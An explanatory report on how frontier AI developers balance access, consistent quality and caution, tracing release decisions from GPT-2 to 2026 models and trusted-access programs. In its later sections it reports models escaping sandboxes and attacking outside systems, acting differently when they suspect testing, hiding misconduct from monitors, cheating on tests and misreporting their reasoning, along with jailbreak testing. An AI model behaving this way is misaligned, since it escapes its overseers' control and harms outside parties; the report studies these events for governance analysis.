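# How Frontier AI Developers Balance User Access, Model Quality and Caution in Releasing Models

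## What a developer has to balance, and why the aims conflict

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. For each new model, the company has to decide whether to release it, to whom, at what price and with which restrictions. It then has to decide how to keep the model working as well as customers expect. All of this work uses the same computers, staff and time, so doing more for one purpose often leaves less for another.

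Recent frontier models include Anthropic's Claude models of 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier by comparison with the most advanced systems of the day, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing. A developer pays to train a model before release, then pays to run it each time someone sends it a request. Inference compute is the computing capacity used to run the model. Reasoning effort is a setting for how long the model works on a problem before it answers. More effort tends to give better answers on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming, but it uses more inference compute.

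Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model in use, including refusals trained into the model, automated filters, monitoring and account checks. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a published policy that sets out which safeguards a developer will require if a model has certain dangerous capabilities. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary and keeps a separate document for legal requirements.

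### Access, consistent quality and caution

Access means who can use a model, how soon, at what price and within what usage limits. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that people also need money, equipment and skill to use a released model. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, but running it on one's own premises took at least eight graphics processors at about $25,000 each, before the cost of servers. A developer could measure access by the number of people eligible to use the model, the number who do, the price, the daily limit and the number of days between the company's own first use and the public's. It would need more than one of these measures, because a free model with a limit of five requests a day reaches many people but is of little use to most of them.

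Consistent quality means that a model sold under one name performs equally well across weeks, users and products. The obvious way to measure this is to run the same set of tasks every week, through each product and type of account, and compare the scores, which will vary by chance even if the model hasn't changed. If a model solves 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 2.5 percentage points, so a drop of less than about 5 points could easily be due to chance. Customers have few other ways to detect a change in quality because, as Solaiman and colleagues note, a developer can change the model behind an interface without notice.

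Consistency is different from high capability. A model that solves 60% of the tasks every week is consistent, while one that solves 90% on Monday and 75% on Thursday is better on both days but inconsistent, which causes problems for anyone who built a product around Monday's version. A model's service can also be inconsistent when its parameters stay the same, because a lower reasoning effort or a stricter filter changes what the user receives.

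Caution means delaying, restricting or refusing a release because of the harm it could do. Its drawbacks are easy to measure in days of delay, people excluded and the share of requests blocked. Nobody can observe the harm it prevents, so developers rely on proxies such as how often hired testers get past the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no problem does not show that the risk is low, particularly when the testers had little time or limited access.

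The word "because" matters in that definition, since companies also hold things back for other reasons. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, lists competition, intellectual property and fear of misuse as reasons for withholding the same items, such as training code. Outsiders can't tell from the restriction alone which reason applies. A fair test is whether the company would lift the restriction if the danger went away, though motives are often mixed. OpenAI offered its GPT-3 models in 2020 only through its own servers, partly for commercial reasons and partly out of concern about mass-produced disinformation, according to Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, explains openness, too, largely as a market strategy of the leading firms.

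Secrecy is also separate from restrictions on use. A developer can restrict what users do with a model and still, as Shevlane suggests, let academic researchers test its inner workings remotely. Conversely, a company can release a model to everybody and say nothing about its training data.

### Where the aims conflict

Access conflicts with caution because a wider audience includes more people who would do harm as well as more who can benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 100,000 belongs to somebody able and willing to cause serious damage. A developer with 1,000 users will probably have no such customer, but one with 100 million should expect about 1,000. Vetting users can lower the rate, but it also limits access. A simple chat window increases both the benefit and the risk, because it saves technical work for unskilled attackers as well as honest experts.

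Caution conflicts with quality because safeguards cannot detect a user's intentions. Many developers use a safety classifier, a separate automated system that detects and blocks potentially harmful requests or answers. A security engineer looking for holes in an employer's software may type exactly what an intruder would type. A stricter classifier stops more intruders, but it also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests, like the engineer's, that it blocks. The engineer then gets a worse product than a novelist who pays the same price for the same model, so quality also becomes less consistent between users. Solaiman and colleagues add that such errors can drive people away, and that filters distort users' impression of the underlying model's quality.

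Access and quality conflict mostly because computing capacity is limited. If N users each send r requests a day, and each request takes c units of inference compute, then N × r × c cannot exceed the developer's daily capacity C. If N doubles and C stays the same, r × c has to halve. The developer can cut r by tightening usage limits, or cut c by reducing reasoning effort or using a smaller model, which users may take a while to notice. Queuing requests helps only at busy hours. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that if new data centers come online late, Anthropic has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive capacity elsewhere. Safeguards such as a classifier that checks every request also use computing capacity.

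Some measures serve two aims at once. A limit on requests saves compute and slows down anyone trying to produce harmful material in bulk. Watching how people misuse a hosted model helps a developer improve its safeguards, and the developer may then be able to admit more users. With wider access, outside researchers may also find flaws that the developer missed. Consistent quality supports caution too, because a safety test applies to the model and settings that the developer tested. If the developer later changes either one, its system card no longer describes what customers are using.

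### Why this is a governance problem

In a large company, these aims usually belong to different departments. Sales and product staff answer for growth, the engineers who run the servers answer for speed and quality, and a safety team answers for misuse. Each can improve its own results while worsening another's. Sales staff, for instance, can sign up more customers than the servers can handle. Someone above the departments has to settle these conflicts, so the balance depends on judgment and some engineering, but also heavily on who holds that authority and what duties the law gives directors.

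A developer collects the revenue from a wide release, while much of the possible harm falls on people who never bought anything. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an ordinary market failure and give the example of sexual images made without consent, where the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to victims. Courts might make companies compensate for some of this harm, but harms are hard to trace to a particular design decision, and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders and users. Competition also discourages caution, because a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Even managers who sincerely want to wait face this pressure.

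Outsiders are also poorly placed to check the result. Developers know what problems came up in training and how a model did on internal tests, but they disclose only part of this, sometimes for good reasons of security or trade secrecy. The leading companies also have internal models stronger than any the public can examine. According to Solaiman and colleagues, these companies rarely if ever share how they reach release decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's own judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most AI risk standards predate these systems and that emerging safety practices often fit badly with established risk management, so even a willing auditor would lack an agreed standard. Critics who think a company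 is too lax or too timid therefore have to rely largely on documents the company wrote.

One response is to take part of the decision away from developers. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) separate how capable a system may become from who may obtain it, and propose that independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes set the terms of access. They argue that companies can classify their own models quickly, but without independent verification. They concede that thresholds written into law are slow and coarse, so they prefer a specialist evaluator. That evaluator would still need the evidence that developers now keep to themselves.

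### From internal use to open weights

A developer has more options than releasing a model or keeping it. Solaiman arranges them along a gradient, from fully closed to fully open, and argues that each step toward openness makes outside research easier and control of risks harder. Five of the six levels on that gradient differ in what outsiders receive:

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do afterward |
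| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed (internal use only) | Nothing directly; they may not know that the model exists | Everything |
| Hosted access | Use the model through the developer's app or website | Monitor, limit, block, change or withdraw it |
| API access (a connection for other software) | Build products on the model, and sometimes adapt it | The same, for each customer separately |
| Downloadable, or open weights | Run, study and alter the model's parameters on their own machines | Enforce a license, with no technical control over existing copies |
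| Fully open | Also inspect the training data and code and try to reproduce the model | The same as for open weights |

In the remaining level, staged release, the developer moves toward openness in steps and studies the effects between them. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion this way in 2022, first as a hosted service and then by publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A developer can also gate most of these forms of release, which means admitting only selected users.

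Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for arrangements that let people use a model without giving them the means to modify or copy it. He compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. The developer needs controls on use, which govern who may use the model and for what, either through the software or through procedures such as vetting. It also needs controls on modification and reproduction, because use controls are fragile if users can remove them. Publishing a model with a piece missing is a poor substitute for these controls. Microsoft researchers tried this with a chatbot called DialoGPT, leaving out the code that produces the text because the output was often offensive. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found replacement code online could use it without restriction.

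Open weights are the hard case because the developer cannot recall them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 of computing. But open weights are also the best form of release for consistent quality, because a user who keeps a local copy can run the same version for as long as the hardware lasts. They also free the user from the developer's usage limits. It is unsettled how dangerous a model must be before the risk outweighs these advantages. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy in the main AI-producing regions, finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

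### GPT-2, an early test

OpenAI ran the first well-known experiment with these choices in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write a plausible page of text. OpenAI announced it that February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote. The company withheld the full version, citing the danger of deceptive or abusive text at scale, and published a version that MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size. It admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. The digital rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was correct, but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up.

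In May OpenAI adopted staged release for GPT-2. It published a model with 355 million parameters and gave the two larger models to research partners, then published the 774-million model in August and the full model in November. The partners' findings gave reasons for both release and caution. In a Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of the text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

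By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The lack of evidence could equally be because the delay gave people time to prepare or because the danger was never large. The delay also could not have kept such a model from the public indefinitely. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and any of them could have published a full-sized model first.

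## Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release

OpenAI made its decisions about GPT-2 four years before it published its first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Leading developers now follow a more formal procedure. They identify ways a new model could cause severe harm and test whether it has the abilities needed to cause that harm. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger requirements. If the model is over the threshold, they test its safeguards and judge the risk that remains. Then they decide whether to release the model, restrict it, delay it or keep it for internal use.

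Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar sequence in established risk management, where an organization also decides at the outset how much risk it will accept. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is a good case for illustrating the steps because OpenAI published its reasoning at several points.

### Threats, tests and the threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two ways that Astra could cause severe cyber harm. A malicious user could use it to attack well-protected systems, or the model could break into systems without authorization while doing another task. For malicious use, OpenAI wrote three scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. It then assessed how much expertise, time,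 money and effort Astra would save an attacker in each. It looked at whole operations because an attacker can split an attack into harmless-looking requests and spread them over several accounts. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organizations don't list misuse scenarios systematically, so OpenAI did more than many, though nobody can know which scenarios such a list leaves out.

The first public warning came on August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, the company had concluded from early tests that it could not rule out the Critical level, which is above High. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

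- It can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, with no human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on hardened targets from start to finish, starting from only a general goal.

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a hardened system has extra protection against attack. By September 1, 2026, the date of *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The paper's wording matches the condition about finding and exploiting unknown flaws.

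Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI thinks this score may be too high because the flaws could have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a smaller test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unreported flaws in the process.

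OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a lab. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas or expert advice. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it could run its own commands outside the browser's protected area. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

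These experiments come closest to what the threshold describes, but OpenAI gives details of only two products, which it doesn't name, and the threshold refers to "many" systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before release, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target. The setup may explain the difference, since longer runs and more helpers can bring out more ability, and OpenAI treats all such results as a lower bound. Rating Astra as Critical was still a judgment call, but probably the right one, because overrating a model delays it by some weeks, while underrating it could lead to the release of a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

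Thresholds leave room for judgment in biology too, where OpenAI rated Astra as High. The threshold on one test of practical laboratory knowledge was 80%. Astra scored 63% if refusals were counted as wrong and 90% if they were counted as right. OpenAI used the higher figure because a model may be able to answer a question it refuses.

### The pause in training

Under the framework, a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI saw why in July, when some of its models escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the models, which did not include Astra, then compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

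OpenAI described its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. Meanwhile, staff isolated the training systems more strictly, attacked them to find weak points and monitored more of the runs.

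OpenAI's accounts of what prompted the pause differ slightly. In its August 18 post, OpenAI gave two causes, the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, but it later linked the pause to the incident alone. It also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fortune also reports that the framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing development of a Critical model. The pause was probably both a planned step and a response to an accident that the framework had failed to prevent. OpenAI decided that it needed a broader approach and said it would extend the framework across training and release.

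OpenAI kept some training on hold for longer. It restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so the delay slowed those versions more than the September release.

Fortune calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. Astra reached the public 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the original timing was unclear, so outsiders can't tell how many of those days were delay.

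### Testing the safeguards

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, then tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of these disallowed requests (95% confidence interval: 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals are far enough apart that chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

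The comparison is biased in Astra's favor, though, because OpenAI generated the prompts with AI attackers that targeted its earlier models. To check that Astra hadn't just learned the attackers' patterns, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training. The percentages also don't account for the classifiers and account checks that, in normal use, would block some of the requests Astra accepts.

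Real attackers, however, can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). This is only an illustration, because actual attempts aren't independent and a serious attack usually takes more than one answer. But it shows why 91.5% shouldn't be read as the share of attacks that Astra would prevent.

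OpenAI also tested the model and its other safeguards together. Its automated searches, part of which used about 200,000 GPU hours, found new jailbreaks that helped with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria of unlocking forbidden help while leaving the model capable enough to be useful. This suggests that a powerful jailbreak would be hard to find, but OpenAI expects some to exist for any model of this kind.

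Other tests covered harm a model might do without a malicious user. OpenAI modeled one on the Hugging Face incident, giving models extremely hard hacking tasks with an easier, forbidden target within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the forbidden target in about 55% of runs at the highest reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this is limited evidence about other situations, and a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute supports that caution. The institute simulated hard cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, such as creating fake identities and trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. With clearer instructions, it took such actions in 2 of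 500 runs.

Astra often showed signs of recognizing that it might be in a test, which makes these numbers harder to interpret. The institute's result would be less alarming if Astra attacked only because it had correctly identified the targets as simulated. Good behavior in other tests would also be less reassuring if it occurred because Astra expected to be watched. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had access to a near-final version for three days, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence in either direction.

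### Judging the remaining risk

OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gave no figure for how much risk would be too much and had no formula for turning these results into a decision. An internal advisory group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided. Both drew on a longer report about the safeguards, parts of which OpenAI keeps private because they could help attackers.

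Monitoring was the hardest part of this judgment. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its written reasoning revealed less, and it sometimes succeeded in hiding misconduct when testers told it to. OpenAI released it anyway, arguing that Astra was less likely to misbehave and that monitoring was only an additional layer of protection.

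One piece of evidence for this was a simulation using 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But the monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, so a model that revealed less in its reasoning could also be flagged less often. Even if Astra does misbehave half as often per task, the number of incidents would stay the same if people gave it twice as many tasks. The argument for release is reasonable if Astra is better behaved, but the tests couldn't fully distinguish good behavior from behavior that looks good to a monitor.

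OpenAI combined several of its options. It delayed Astra, then released it to the public with strict safeguards. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with vetted defenders in its Daybreak program to get access later. It warned that the safeguards would at first interrupt more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted. When the risk is uncertain, it makes sense to start with strict safeguards that can be loosened later, because a company can't undo an attack.

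### Outside testing of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The new model was again Critical in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that it was also OpenAI's first public release to be High in AI self-improvement, the framework's category for skill at AI research. Before the release, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, access to the model. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of it, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

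According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers got access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI sent updated versions on November 6, and SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13.

The main finding came from a test in which SecureBio asked models to help get dangerous sequences past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. SecureBio switched off OpenAI's separate biology classifiers to see what the models would refuse by themselves. Earlier models had refused every request under these conditions, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, although the same methods might have worked for the dangerous one. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused 100% of the requests.

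Versions with the full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the correction probably made no difference to how the model would answer an ordinary user's requests of the kind tested. It restored a second layer of protection if someone gets past the classifiers or OpenAI switches them off for a trusted user. That is an improvement, and OpenAI might have missed the problem without an outside tester. But SecureBio checked the correction with the same test that had exposed the problem, so the result is weaker evidence about dangerous tasks the test doesn't cover.

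This timetable left room for a correction. SecureBio found the missing refusals within four days, OpenAI had an updated version a week later, and SecureBio had another week to check it. But the final report arrived on a Friday and the release followed on Tuesday, so if the report had contained a new problem that took weeks of retraining to fix, OpenAI would have had to postpone the launch with four days' notice. The August delay makes it more believable that OpenAI could have done so, but that delay began with OpenAI's own tests. SecureBio's account gives no sign that the testers could block a release or that the two sides had agreed in advance what result would stop one.

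Other outside testers had less time. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, only from April 2 to April 9, 2026. The UK institute couldn't finish some of its tests of how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra. A poor result doesn't necessarily stop a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, it refused 66% of high-risk biology requests while the best models refused over 90%.

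Short testing periods are defensible in practice because standard tests can expose a fault in days, as SecureBio's did. It also makes sense for a developer to fix a fault instead of canceling the model, so the lack of a public decision against release is weak evidence that testers are powerless. A stronger arrangement would define before testing starts which results count as failing, and set the launch date only after the final report.

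### Keeping the strongest models internal

A developer can also decide that a model should never go to the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of November 24, describes a debate about this inside both companies. It relies on more than two dozen sources, most of them anonymous. The case for keeping the strongest models internal runs roughly as follows, although the point about wider exposure is only implicit in the report:

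1. *The companies have much stronger models than the public can use.* Mills points to an unreleased version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.
2. *Developers can't reliably control these models.* The sources say that the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.
3. *The usual checks are getting weaker.* Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model can also become better at cheating on them. Some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it, which means that a good test result may not justify a release.
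4. *A public release would expose more people to harm.* Many more people would use the model, some of them malicious, and the developer would have less control over what they did with it.
5. *The public could still benefit.* The company could run the model itself and offer narrower products for business, science or mathematics.

The mathematical results make the capability claim easy to accept. Outsiders can't check the claim about control, and the insiders disagree. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra do support the worry about weaker checks.

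A company may also be able to monitor its own use of a model more closely than its customers' use. OpenAI monitors all internal work in which Astra uses tools, and staff can stop a task. Its monitoring of customers is less complete because, for some connections used by outside software, the system can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the model.

The promise of public benefit is weaker if only its developer can use a model, because the company then chooses which problems the model works on, and independent researchers lose the chance to find flaws the company missed.

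Anthropic identified the main difficulty when it told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

The Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic's point, since unreleased models caused it during a test. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta also reported models escaping from sandboxes in internal testing. The UK institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. These incidents are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in August, reported by Axios,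 that its guardrails prevented the kinds of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

Using a model inside the company that develops it can create risks that ordinary customer use doesn't. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do sensitive internal work, such as writing the developer's code, running its safety research or producing training data. Such a model could tamper with safety research, plant weaknesses in software or corrupt its successor's training data. Thieves could also steal it, and insiders could misuse it with little outside oversight.

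Whether internal-only use is safer therefore depends on the danger. It keeps the model away from most malicious customers, but it also keeps the model close to the company's most sensitive systems, which is a problem if the main worry is that the model will act without authorization. The staff concerns in Mills's report are largely about control, so they are reasons to limit training and internal use at least as much as release.

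A developer should therefore treat its own first use of a model as a release decision. OpenAI moved in this direction with Astra, beginning with a period of restricted internal use. It now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as intended, before employees can use it.

Outsiders still see little of how developers use their models internally. Charnock and colleagues note that California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send regular summaries to the state. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a developer has used its model. Neither specifies what information a developer must disclose about internal use.

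Researchers propose that developers report, among other things, how long internal models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers could publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors. This would reduce the risk of exposing trade secrets, but the researchers acknowledge that if a company reveals it is moving much more computing power to internal use, its competitors may feel pressure to do the same.

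## Choosing who gets a restricted model

A developer that considers a model too dangerous for the public can still give it to selected outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI do this through trusted access programs, which give vetted users a model with some safeguards lifted. Most of these users defend computer systems, and some do biological research. The developer has to decide how much proof to ask applicants for and which uses to allow, and it needs a way to notice if it has let in the wrong person.

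### Checking users and limiting what they can do

The rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company rewrote in October 2026, show how such a program works. An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work and apply for one of three tiers:

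- **Defense Access** covers work such as analyzing malware, responding to break-ins and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Individuals and organizations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- **Red Team Access** adds exploit development and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 people each.
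- **Specialized Access** covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. The limit is 25 people per organization, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

The higher tiers require more evidence. A company's own testing team, for example, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and must show its skill through certifications, public research or a redacted test report. The company must also attest to security measures such as background checks and phishing-resistant logins, because anyone who took over an approved account would get the same permissions.

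Approval covers only one subject. A security team still faces the usual biology safeguards, so a mistaken approval does less damage than if it lifted every safeguard. Anthropic normally keeps users' data for a limited time (30 days for its Mythos models) to look for misuse, though some organizations are exempt. If it sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion", but the user will still have any exploit they have already written.

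### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic initially chose partners itself instead of taking applications. In April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier reports in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* that Mythos turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship managed two. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, through a program called Project Glasswing. Many other organizations depend on the partners' software, so fixing one flaw in it can protect a lot of people.

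On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, some of them in power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos to the public, but it released such a model publicly a week later.

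Anthropic offered one underlying model under two names. It launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone, with classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, was the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The public could now use the model for most programming and office work, while Anthropic withheld the dangerous uses.

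Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* points out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic may have finished its new safeguards in the week after June 2, or it may have been too pessimistic about them on that date. Outsiders could not tell which from its condition for a public release, which was that safeguards be "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse".

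Anthropic widened access in steps after a US export-control order interrupted it in June. In August, it let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that someone with direct access to a model can try to steer it toward an attack, while someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less to work with. The company also began helping security firms build Mythos into their own products on this principle. Such products can reach defenders who would never pass a full application or never attempt one. They still carry some risk, because an attacker could submit somebody else's code and use the resulting list of flaws.

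Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public could now use Fable to look for software flaws, but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic also enrolled the first members of its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it had developed with the US government. At first, only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1.

The October rules then let security professionals in general, including individuals, apply for access to Mythos models. On November 9, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the newest version, Mythos 5.2. The public version, Fable 5.2, was again the same model with stronger safeguards.

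By then, restricting Mythos alone would not have been enough. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without safeguards on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, the restricted model from September. Anthropic doesn't reserve the Opus line for vetted users, so Opus 5.5's higher score helps explain why the verification program now covers several lines of models and distinguishes between uses.

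### How OpenAI's program compares

OpenAI also began with a small group and added tiers. By June 2026, it offered verified defenders GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards and had a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorized attacks. In August, it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The Stack, a technology news site, described one as for defensive work and the other as letting companies "go on offense". GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first because of concerns about misuse.

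By late November, the two companies' cybersecurity programs compared as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue, from age 18 |
| What individuals get | Mythos 5.2 and other recent models, for defensive work | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some older models, but standard safeguards on Astra |
| For organizations only | Offensive testing, with a higher tier for critical systems | Daybreak Red, with fewer refusals on Astra and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
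| Use in services for customers | Possible with separate approval, if customers can't prompt the model | Not allowed in these tiers; OpenAI has a separate partner program |

Anthropic gives individuals its strongest model but limits what they can do with it, while OpenAI loosens safeguards for individuals only on its weaker models. A freelance researcher who wants to confirm a suspected flaw may therefore get more help from Anthropic. Neither company lets individuals apply on their own for its offensive tier.

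The selection criteria differ too. Anthropic lists the documents that each kind of applicant for Red Team Access needs. OpenAI weighs identity, risk and intended use, along with the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security vendor can demonstrate that ability more easily than a hospital with three technicians can.

OpenAI's biology program is narrower. According to the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it is for select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which also considers their biosafety and security controls. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can hinder beneficial research.

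### Whether defenders gain by going first

Defenders who get a model like Mythos a few months early can fix software flaws before attackers have a similar tool. But they have to find each flaw, confirm it, report it, write a patch and get users to install it within those months. They also lose their lead if attackers get an equally good model elsewhere or get through the vetting.

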